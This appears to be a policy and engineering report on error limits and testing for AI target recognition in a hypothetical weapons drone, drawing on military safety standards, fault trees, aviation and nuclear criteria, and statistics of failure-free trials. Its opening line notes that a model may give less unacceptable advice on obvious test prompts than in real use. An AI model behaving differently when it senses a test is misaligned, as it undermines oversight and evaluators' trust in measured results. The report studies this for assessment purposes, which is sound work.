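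A force that tests a model with prompts that are obviously tests may measure a lower rate of unacceptable advice than its staff will get in actual use. Chupilkin recommends comparing obvious tests with less obvious ones. If the two rates differ, the error limit should apply to the higher one.

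## Numerical limits in safety standards and earlier weapons

The cost rule weighs a wrongful attack against a missed target. Safety engineers usually start from the harm alone, and the worse a failure could be, the rarer they require it to be. They have applied this method to aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons for decades, so it is an obvious place to look for a numerical limit for AI.

### From severity to a permitted probability

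American military programmes follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known by its number, MIL-STD-882E. It deals with mishaps, which are events that result in unintentional death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Engineers list the hazards that could lead to a mishap and put each one in a severity category:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
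- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- Negligible: anything less.

The top severity category, catastrophic, has no upper limit. It includes a mishap that kills one soldier, one that kills a busload of people, and one that destroys a $10 million drone.

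Engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is and read the level of risk from a matrix:

| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
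| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard there. Unless the hazard is eliminated, the risk of a mishap that could kill someone is always rated Medium or higher.

The matrix is mandatory unless a programme gets approval for a tailored one, but the numerical ranges come from an optional appendix. The only figure in the main text is for Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The bands are also uneven, and Remote covers a thousandfold range, so a weapon that wrongly kills someone once in 1,100 missions gets the same rating as one that does so once in 900,000.

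The appendix also lets the programme choose the denominator, which could be missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or the life of one item. Suppose the invented drone causes a fatal mishap once in two million missions. Measured per mission, the probability is Improbable and the risk is Medium. If each drone flies 1,000 missions in its life, the chance per drone is 1 in 2,000, which makes the probability Remote and the risk Serious. For a fleet of 100 such drones, the chance of at least one fatal mishap is about 5 percent, which makes the probability Probable and the risk High. Programmes must document their numerical definitions, so an outsider with access to the file could at least see which denominator they chose.

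### Who accepts the risk

The level of risk determines who must accept it. A briefing published by NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, quotes the Department of Defense's rule at the time. A service's top acquisition executive had to accept High risks, a programme executive officer Serious ones, and the programme manager Medium and Low ones. The department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) later replaced the systems engineering part of the rules, so the present assignments may differ in detail.

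The matrix therefore doesn't prohibit anything, because a programme can still field a weapon with a High risk of killing people by accident if a senior enough official agrees. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, which is as circular as the "acceptable levels" in Directive 3000.09. But the standard does produce a signed record containing a number or a level, which the directive does not clearly require.

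A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. This is a good rule for a faulty ejection seat, because the representative speaks for the people who might die, but civilians on the ground have no such representative.

Local commands can loosen the scheme further. A 2026 Air Force supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, merges Medium and Low risks into a single Low category that a squadron commander or director can approve. A fatal mishap rated Improbable, which is a Medium risk under the standard, would be a Low risk there.

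Engineers are supposed to reduce a risk before accepting it, and the standard ranks the ways of doing so. The best is to remove the hazard by design, followed by altering the design to reduce the risk, adding a safety device and adding a warning. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. Telling operators to double-check the drone's nominations would fall in this last group.

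### What changed in 2023

The current text is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which adds a first set of changes to the 2012 edition. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes, none of which concerns AI or autonomy. Their purpose was to address civilian harm, as the Pentagon's 2022 action plan on the subject had required. They defined the term, mentioned it in the foreword, and added rules on mitigating civilian harm to the examples of requirements that a programme should identify. The action plan had also called for safety reviews to cover specific features, such as a way to abort a weapon after launch, but none of these appears on Hales's list.

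The working group also looked for a civilian standard that could replace the military one. It identified 31 candidates, found only one worth evaluating, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. The group then began looking for gaps in the existing standard to prepare for a new edition. Meanwhile, programmes that buy neural networks are using software rules from 2012.

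### Why software gets tasks instead of a probability

A bolt wears out, and engineers can estimate when by breaking a lot of bolts. Software doesn't wear out. As the *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*, a joint-service guide from 2010, explains, it fails when it meets conditions that its designers did not anticipate or coded wrongly. Predicting its failure rate means predicting how often those conditions will occur. The Department of Defense standard calls this "difficult at best" and tells programmes to judge software by how much control it has and how bad the resulting mishap could be. There are five control categories:

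1. Autonomous software controls hardware that could cause a mishap, and nothing else can detect a fault and step in.
2. Semi-autonomous software also controls such hardware, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. The category includes displays that an operator must respond to immediately.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or provides information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards.
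4. Influential software provides safety-related information to an operator, who doesn't have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. Software with no safety impact does none of this.

These terms don't match those in Directive 3000.09. A weapon that is semi-autonomous under the directive, because an operator selects each target, might contain software in category 2 or 3 here.

The category and the severity together determine the "level of rigour", meaning how thoroughly the programme must analyse and test the software. If a failure could kill, software in categories 1 and 2 needs in-depth safety testing and analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code. Category 3 software does not need the code analysis, and category 4 software does not need the design analysis either. If a programme skips tasks required at the top level, it must record the software's contribution as a High risk,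 and then either pay for those tasks or ask someone to accept the risk.

On its own, the drone's recognition software belongs in category 1. If an operator approves each attack, the supplier could argue for category 3 and save the cost of analysing the code. That classification would be lenient if the operator sees only what the drone's own camera and software put on the screen, because category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards.

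The required tasks are also poorly suited to neural networks. The handbook's example list of tasks for the highest-risk software includes testing nearly every branch in the code. In a typical image classifier, processing a single photograph of a bus runs almost all of the code, because the classifier's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers rather than on branches. A development team could complete every task on the list without discovering that the software mistakes buses for troop carriers.

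In one respect, however, recognition software is easier to treat as hardware than ordinary software is. It makes mistakes often enough for testers to measure an error rate in a stated setting. The standard's reason for avoiding probabilities is therefore weaker for the drone's classifier than for, say, the code that arms its warhead.

### A fault tree for the drone

A fault tree begins with the event that engineers want to prevent and works back to the failures that could cause it. If two independent failures must both happen to cause the event, engineers multiply their probabilities.

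Suppose an authority limits the drone to one fatal mishap in a million missions when it attacks on its own. Besides the classifier, the drone has an interlock, a separate receiver that blocks the weapon unless the vehicle is transmitting on a military frequency. The interlock fails in one mission in a thousand. For the drone to kill civilians by mistake, the classifier must nominate a civilian vehicle and the interlock must fail to block the attack:

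P(fatal mishap) = P(classifier fails) × P(interlock fails)

1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000

So the classifier may fail in one mission in a thousand, which would take thousands of trials to demonstrate.

According to the handbook, engineers must set the probability of a software failure to 1 if they have no analysis or assurance to support a lower figure. The drone's chance of a fatal mishap then becomes 1 × 1/1,000, which is a thousand times the limit. If the engineers have no evidence about the classifier, the interlock alone has to meet the limit, by failing no more than once in a million missions. Alternatively, they could add a second independent interlock as reliable as the first.

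The assumption that software always fails is almost exactly right for the drone in the town. The classifier labels 2 percent of civilian vehicles as military, and the town has 950 civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, the chance of a mission without a false alarm is 0.98<sup>950</sup>, or about 5 in a billion. To fail in only one mission in a thousand, the software would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 950,000 vehicles, roughly 19,000 times lower than its current rate. Better recognition software will help, but a gap that large suggests that most of the protection has to come from other safeguards.

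The interlock's failure rate also needs a unit. If the interlock fails once per thousand missions, the drone's chance of a fatal mishap is about 0.1 percent per mission. But if it fails once per thousand attacks it has to block, the 19 false alarms in an average mission give it 19 chances to fail, and the chance of a fatal mishap rises to about 1.9 percent per mission.

Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, which is hard to guarantee. An old army lorry that now delivers vegetables but still has its original paint and radio could fool both the camera and the receiver. If the classifier meets its target but the interlock fails in one in ten of the missions where the classifier fails, the probability that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit.

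*Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) works through several fault trees. In one, the software always fails to display a warning and the operator fails to act one time in a thousand, so the mishap also happens one time in a thousand. The operator's failure rate is a nominal value and may be too low for someone who has to check dozens of nominations quickly.

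Smith's largest example, an invented missile launcher, shows how far a calculated risk can fall when engineers claim credit for software by assuming it will sometimes work. If the software always fails, the probability of an accidental launch is about one in a million. If it fails one time in ten, the probability is about four in a trillion. The tenfold improvement in the software makes the launcher look about 270,000 times safer, probably because several software failures appear in the same chain and the fault tree multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. A reviewer should be suspicious of such a result, because copies of the same program tend to share the same faults.

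The handbook acknowledges that assigning probabilities to software failures "is not a mature discipline". It describes programmes that lower the failure probability they assign to software for each assurance task completed. The size of each reduction reflects an opinion about how much the task helped, and for a classifier a measured error rate would be better evidence.

### The British rule

In American practice, a programme can stop reducing a risk once the right official accepts it. The standard says that programmes should reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level, but only "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". British safety law puts more of the burden on whoever creates the risk, who must reduce it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway. The court held that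 an employer may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The Health and Safety Executive, the civilian regulator, added rough figures in 2001. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as generally intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The ALARP test applies to risks in between.

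If the drone already met its limit of one in a million missions and a £500 filter would halve the risk, an American programme manager could accept the risk, but a British one would probably have to fit the filter or explain why not. The Ministry of Defence also expects suppliers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case suits machine learning better than a list of coding tasks does, because a supplier who has tested a system only in the desert can't easily show that it is safe in a town.

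ALARP relies on judgment about what is disproportionate, so determined programme managers can usually argue that the next improvement isn't worth making. It also protects some people better than others. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed claims to proceed over a 2003 incident in Iraq in which one British tank hit another by mistake. The claimants argued that the Ministry of Defence should have provided better equipment and training for recognising vehicles. Civilians hit in the same way abroad would find it much harder to get such a claim heard.

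### One in a billion flight hours

Airliner certification uses a stricter figure. In the United States and Europe, a catastrophic failure condition, normally one that would destroy the aircraft and kill most people aboard, must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. They also forbid designs in which any single failure could be catastrophic.

The reasoning behind the figure is public. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Around a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them. Both the factor of a tenth and the 100 conditions are open to dispute, but making them public lets critics see which assumptions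 to challenge. A military authority could set a limit for the drone in the same way from the record of human mistakes, but no one has the denominators needed to turn those mistakes into rates.

If the drone's missions last ten hours, a limit of one fatal mishap per million missions equals one per ten million hours, which is a hundred times more lenient than the airliner figure. The comparison is rough because the airliner figure applies to each failure condition separately, while the drone's limit covers the whole mission.

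Aviation doesn't assign failure probabilities to software either. Under the main industry standard, DO-178C, software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 development and checking objectives, while software that could cause only minor problems must meet 26. This depends on rating the severity correctly. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the plane's nose down, as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond correctly in time. Unintended activations contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

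### Standards for machine learning

Regulators have started to write standards for machine learning, but these mostly cover process. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap separates "learned" AI, whose algorithms stay fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The distinction is useful for error limits because a rate measured before deployment could apply to learned AI, at least until its surroundings change, but might soon stop applying to learning AI.

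The European aviation regulator's 2024 guidance covers software that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers who follow it define the conditions in which the software will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and check how well the trained model generalises. The guidance gives no general error rate because developers choose measures and targets that suit the application.

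A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, TR 5469, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for the first class. The second also needs extra properties and methods, which developers can identify. For the third, no known set of properties and methods is sufficient. A deep neural network that recognises vehicles would be hard to place in the first class. For the other two, the sensible response is to surround the network with simpler parts that engineers know how to assess, like the drone's interlock.

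Military guidance has moved in a similar direction. The Department of Defense's safety precepts for unmanned systems (2023) include sections on managing machine learning and bounding autonomous functions. According to a presentation published by NDIA, the guide adds detail to the existing safety tasks for systems with more autonomy. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) presents a Navy scheme of 14 level-of-rigour tasks for AI across five stages.

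The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) allows programmes to tailor their tasks if the buyer and the developer both agree. They could therefore require tests with unfamiliar vehicles or altered images without waiting for a new standard, but they could also remove tasks they find inconvenient.

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard because the military standard gives little detail on which mitigations suit each level of risk. That would help with a vehicle's brakes or steering, but the car industry has no rule for software that decides what to attack.

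### Is a mistaken attack a mishap?

All of these military limits apply to mishaps. If the drone's operator approves an attack on a bus that the software has mislabelled as a troop carrier, the weapon works properly and hits what the operator aimed at, so the attack may not count as a mishap.

The Department of Defense standard defines a mishap as an event that causes "unintentional" death, injury or damage. The operator meant to fire and meant to kill the people in the vehicle, which suggests that the deaths were intentional. The definition also includes environmental damage from planned events, but it has no similar provision for deaths from planned events, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that those deaths aren't mishaps.

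But the operator did not intend to kill bus passengers. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons treats intent this way, since its purpose is to limit failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and it calls for system safety as part of the design. The safety standard also directs engineers to consider effects on the public. On this reading, a software fault caused the wrong people to die, and their deaths were an accident even though someone pressed a button in between.

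The 2023 change has a definition of civilian harm, quoted by DeLuca and Vega (2024) in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, that covers civilian deaths and injuries from military operations during hostilities. That clearly includes the bus. But this definition is separate from the definition of a mishap, and neither their paper nor Hales reports any change to the mishap definition. A programme can therefore list civilian harm among its requirements without using the risk matrix to assess mistaken attacks.

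Congress may adopt a broader term for reporting. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a House proposal that would define a "covered AI incident" to include cases where an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could. The attack on the bus would fit this definition much more easily.

The second reading seems better, at least for attacks caused by a recognition error, because otherwise the most likely way for the drone to kill the wrong people would be outside its safety analysis. Foreseen collateral damage is different, since the commander has knowingly accepted it. But the second reading would also make human crews a High risk. In the hypothetical desert trial, they mislabelled 4 percent of civilian vehicles, which is in the Probable band when counted per vehicle. The matrix was designed for accidents such as a missile exploding in its tube, where one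 in a million is achievable. In combat target identification, almost nothing would meet its limits, and officials would end up routinely accepting High risks. A programme would do better to put mistaken attacks on its hazard list with a separate limit, which it could base on human performance.

### Nuclear weapons: one in a billion

In a letter of March 1968, Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set limits on the risk of accidental nuclear detonation that are among the strictest and longest-lasting in the military. The chance of such a detonation was not to exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in abnormal ones, such as a fire or plane crash. Under a related criterion, if the conventional explosive around the nuclear material detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than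 four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Earlier proposals had been much looser. According to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013), an Army study in 1955 reasoned that accidental nuclear explosions on American soil would be acceptable if they were no more frequent than natural disasters that did similar damage. That put the acceptable risk at 1 in 100,000 per year for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 per year for an atomic bomb. The reasoning behind the 1968 figures is harder to trace, but two bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in the previous 26 months, at Palomares in Spain and near Thule in Greenland. With about 30,000 weapons in the stockpile, a one in a billion risk for each weapon meant roughly a 1 in 33,000 chance that any of them would detonate in normal conditions.

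Nobody can test a weapon a billion times, so engineers at Sandia National Laboratories redesigned the weapons to make the claim believable. They isolated the parts needed for detonation behind "strong links", switches that operate only when they receive a unique signal. They also added "weak links", components that reliably fail in a fire before the strong links do. The first bomb with the full design entered service in the late 1970s. Older weapons remained in use for years, and in 1990 the Pentagon removed one type of nuclear missile from alert bombers because of safety concerns. The criteria are still in force.

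The nuclear safety limits lasted partly because engineers found a way to meet them using simple components whose behaviour in a fire they could predict from physics. For the drone, the equivalent would be putting the strictest requirement on the interlock and a looser one on the classifier. But there is almost never a reason to detonate a nuclear weapon, while the drone has to attack when it is supposed to, so the drone's interlock can't be nearly as restrictive.

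### Cluster munitions: 1 percent

A cluster munition scatters small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In June 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 US forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded across the range of environments in which they were meant to be used. Until then, a combatant commander had to approve the use of any that exceeded the limit.

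Gates's policy defended cluster munitions as legitimate weapons with clear military value, and presented the limit as a way to keep them while reducing harm to civilians. It came three weeks after more than 100 states had adopted the text of a treaty banning most cluster munitions. A 2001 policy had already set an equivalent goal of 99 percent reliability for future bomblets.

The Pentagon abandoned the deadline about a year before it was due to take effect. In November 2017, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan issued a policy that let commanders keep using the old munitions until there were enough better ones, but set no date for this. New purchases had to meet the 1 percent limit or have advanced features, such as bomblets that disable themselves. Officials argued that replacements weren't ready and that giving up the old stock would leave forces short of firepower in a major war, especially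 one in Korea.

In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine artillery shells containing bomblets with a stated failure rate of up to 2.35 percent. At the maximum rate, a thousand shells with 72 bomblets each would leave about 1,700 unexploded bomblets, compared with 720 at the 1 percent limit. The 2.35 percent figure also depends on test conditions. The Congressional Research Service has noted that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 percent, while clearance specialists often report 10 to 30 percent.

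Unlike Directive 3000.09, the 2008 policy set a clear limit and a deadline. But it was due to take away a weapon that commanders thought they needed before they had a substitute, and a later official could reverse it with a memorandum. An error limit for AI would face the same pressure, especially if the military had already retired the people or equipment that previously did the job.

### Casualty cut-off values

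US forces have also used a noncombatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior official must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the value was about 30, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike above it. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved.

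Cut-off values for expected civilian deaths rest on the idea that decisions likely to kill more civilians need someone more accountable to make them. The signatures in the safety matrix follow the same idea, and neither sets a maximum. The values varied between campaigns, and US targeting doctrine appears to have dropped the term around 2018. Israel used a similar cut-off in Gaza. According to a later New York Times investigation, an order in October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives, far more than they could usually approve before. A cut-off value can easily become an allowance, since officers have little reason to look for a less harmful option if the estimate is already below it.

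These estimates also leave out misidentification, the error that matters most for recognition software. They predict harm to people near the target, assuming the force has identified the target correctly. If the drone mistakes an isolated bus for a troop carrier, the estimate could be zero because the passengers aren't counted as people near the target.

Those errors can be added up, but a limit applied only to individual strikes can miss the total. In the town, the drone nominates an average of 19 civilian vehicles. With two people in each, attacking everything it nominated could kill 38 civilians, more than the 2003 cut-off of 30. Yet no single attack would be expected to kill anywhere near that many, so a cut-off applied to each strike would never require a senior official's approval. A limit for AI targeting should apply to the whole mission or campaign as well as to each strike.

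### Nuisance limits for collision avoidance

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system is the closest precedent for a false-alarm limit. Its designers limited nuisance activations by making the system act only after a human pilot would have acted.

This makes the limit testable without an enormous number of flights, because pilots can fly towards the ground, show when they would recover, and compare that with when the system acts. The limit has also survived, and the Air Force later put the technology on the F-35. Unlike the 1 percent rule for bomblets, the limit protects the people who operate the system, who notice every violation and can complain the same day.

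A similar rule for the drone would be to hold fire whenever a trained crew with the same footage would, which is close to Schmitt and Thurnher's reasonable attacker. This rule would be harder to check than the collision system's. The collision system can calculate the last safe moment from the aircraft's speed and a terrain map, and the ground is always a real hazard. The drone has no such map of which lorries are military, and the people in a wrongly attacked lorry cannot report the error as a pilot can report an unnecessary intervention.

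## How many trials a low error rate takes to show

An authority that has chosen an error limit needs evidence that the system meets it. The simplest test is to run a fixed number of trials and pass the system only if it makes no errors. The number of trials needed depends on how strict the limit is and how much risk the authority will accept that a system over the limit passes by luck.

### The failure-free test

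Suppose the limit on the invented drone's false-alarm rate is 2 percent, and the software examines one civilian vehicle in each trial. If its true rate is exactly 2 percent, it has a 0.98 chance of getting one vehicle right and a 0.98<sup>n</sup> chance of getting n in a row right. Testers usually want that chance to be at most 5 percent, so that a drone at or above the limit would seldom pass. For any limit p, they need

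(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. If the testers allow one error, they have to add the chance of exactly one error, n × p × (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>, to the left-hand side of the first formula, and the number of trials rises by more than half.

| Error limit | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error allowed |
|---|---|---|
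| 2 percent | 149 | 236 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answers as the first column, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials.

Passing the test gives the authority 95 percent confidence, which means that a drone with an error rate at or above the limit would have failed at least 95 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that this drone has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the drone was to meet the limit before anyone tested it.

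A system can be well within the limit and still fail this test. A drone with a true false-alarm rate of 1 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 149 vehicles without an error. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a rate of about 0.07 percent, or one twenty-eighth of the limit. If the testers used 236 vehicles and allowed one error, a rate of about one-ninth of the limit would give it the same chance.

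Testers have to decide before they start how many errors they will allow. Suppose they plan for 2,995 trials with no errors, see one error, and then extend the test to 4,740 trials as if they had allowed one error all along. A system exactly at the limit of one error in a thousand then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

A measured rate needs a margin too. If the drone raised 20 false alarms among 1,000 civilian vehicles, its measured rate would be 2 percent, but testers could be 95 percent confident only that its true rate was below about 2.9 percent.

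Running this many trials is manageable when each trial is one vehicle, but less so when each is a mission. The drone's fault tree allowed the classifier to fail in one mission in a thousand. Showing that it meets this limit takes 2,995 ten-hour missions, which would keep ten drones in the air without a break for about four months. Over the town, the drones would have to pass 2.8 million civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Showing that the whole weapon meets its limit of one fatal mishap in a million missions would take 100 drones about 34 years of continuous flight.

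### When trials are not independent

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions in which the force will use the system, and that the system doesn't change. All three assumptions are doubtful for a weapon.

Recognition errors come in clusters. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of military vehicles taken from three videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81, 88 and 45 percent of the pictures correctly in the three videos. Testing on only the first two would not have revealed the low accuracy on the third, however many frames they contained.

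Near-identical pictures also make the number of trials look larger than it is. If testers photograph 60 lorries from 50 angles each, and the software gets a given lorry either always right or always wrong, the 3,000 pictures amount to only 60 trials. Sixty trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 4.9 percent, whereas 3,000 independent trials without an error would support a limit of one in a thousand.

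### Recognition under changed conditions

Unfamiliar surroundings can make a model much less accurate. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. When the training and test images were randomly split from the same scenes, the best model named the right type 96.4 percent of the time. The same model scored 19.5 percent when it was trained on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested on images from a city, a factory area and woodland. The best of the ten models in that harder test scored 33.6 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

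*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, November 2026) repeated the experiment with a different network. After training on the simple scenes, the network scored 96.8 percent on new images from those scenes and 22.8 percent on the complex ones. Testing it on more images of sandstone would only have measured the 96.8 percent more precisely.

Accuracy fell partly because the networks had learned the ground as well as the vehicles. In the random split, with the vehicle blacked out, a network still identified its type correctly 63.3 percent of the time. But hiding the background raised accuracy in the complex scenes only from 22.8 to 30.8 percent, so most of the drop must have other causes, such as buildings and trees that block or distort the radar echo.

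The drone's performance might not fall as far, because its task is easier than telling 40 vehicle types apart, and mistaking one civilian car for another would not be a false alarm. Still, these results are a good reason to give the desert figure almost no weight in the town.

Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. Shaya found that it averaged 57 percent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, and 26 percent when the gap was 45 degrees. Adding training images from the new angle for most vehicles made the network worse at recognizing the rest. At the 45-degree gap, it misidentified 89.5 percent of the images of those left out as one of the vehicles with added images. If a force collected many images of military vehicles from a new altitude but none of local minibuses, the software might well label the minibuses as military.

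Weather has a similar effect on cameras. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested a model that recognised 81 percent of military vehicles in clear pictures. Its accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when simulated rain covered 80 percent of the picture, but by only 22 points when six solid bars covered the same share. A tester who tried only solid obstacles, such as walls and tree trunks, would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

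Testing in mixed weather gives little evidence about rare conditions, because they get few trials. If 1 percent of 2,995 trials take place in snow, testers have about 30 snowy trials. Even if all 30 are free of errors, the error rate in snow could be as high as 9.5 percent. Such a rate would hardly affect the yearly average, but a winter campaign would have snow every day. The authority should therefore set a minimum number of trials for each condition that matters, even though this multiplies the total.

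### An enemy who adapts and a model that changes

Random trials estimate how often errors occur by chance, but an enemy will look for them on purpose. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) that subtle changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose that one paint pattern in 10,000 makes a troop carrier look civilian to the drone. Testers who tried 2,995 patterns at random would probably miss it. An enemy who found it could paint every troop carrier that way, and the miss rate would rise from 5 percent to nearly 100 percent. Testers who deliberately try to fool the software can find some of these weaknesses, but if they find none, that result can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how hard the enemy will look.

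Retraining violates the last assumption. The Department of Defense warns that frequent changes to AI systems make it harder to generalise from any particular test. If the drone's supplier retrains the model every month, the model tested will be three versions out of date by the time a four-month test ends.

A quick check of a new version can be misleading. In research by van Woerden and colleagues, retraining the last layer of one model raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88 percent, but its average accuracy across all levels of simulated snow, calculated from their scores, rose only from about 30 to 32 percent. A supplier who compared the two versions only on clear pictures would report a large improvement that hardly existed in snow. How much retesting a change to a system in service should trigger is a separate question, but trials of the old version can't count in full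 towards the new one.

### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Even if every assumption held, some limits would be too strict to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system limited to one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and the researchers thought testers could rarely afford more than ten units.

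They also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how quickly the software improves, and extend the curve. For six programs from an earlier experiment, they calculated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find just the last fault that had to be fixed before the software was good enough.

The other shortcut is redundancy. If several teams write separate versions of a program, multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a very low rate of joint failure, but the result is valid only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can reveal this dependence when failures are common, but can't rule it out when they are rare. If each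 version fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail together once in 100,000, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

The drone's interlock raises the same problem, since its fault tree multiplies the failure rates of the interlock and the classifier. Here testers can measure the link directly by checking whether the interlock blocks the attack each time the classifier raises a false alarm. At 19 false alarms per mission over the town, they would have 2,995 cases after about 158 missions. But this is practical only because the classifier is so bad. If it failed in only one mission in a thousand, collecting that many cases would take about 3 million missions, which is no better than testing the whole weapon.

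A computer that takes a tenth of a second per picture could classify pictures of 2.8 million vehicles in a little over three days. But someone would still have to obtain pictures of that many different vehicles, in the right surroundings, and know what each vehicle was.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by considering each kind of evidence in turn. They found that combining testing with other evidence supports stronger claims, but that these can still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some applications require. In a later retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set the fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that readers often attribute to them. They explained that what engineers can show depends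 on the system and the evidence available.

Despite this argument, a force still has to test its recognition system. It can check the drone's 2 percent limit with the number of vehicles it can run in an afternoon, and with enough effort it can even test for a limit of one failure in a thousand missions. The argument does apply to the limit for the whole weapon. An authority that can't get evidence for such a limit could refuse to field the weapon or openly accept a looser limit. Littlewood and Strigini prefer either course to certifying a system on inadequate evidence.

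### Simulation and prior evidence

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists several methods that can supplement physical trials. One is simulation, which can run millions of missions cheaply, including some too dangerous to stage. Simulation is particularly good at finding faults, because testers can use the range to check an error that appears in it.

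A clean result is harder to interpret because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, even with enough trials there is still doubt about the simulator and whatever decides which answers are correct. This doubt is serious for recognition software. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated radar images don't generalise well to real ones, and attributes this at least partly to the simulators' simplifications. Testers can run the same vehicles through the simulator and the real sensor and compare the error rates. But a few hundred real trials can only show that the two roughly agree on common errors, not that the simulator includes the one-in-a-million event that the simulated missions were supposed to rule out.

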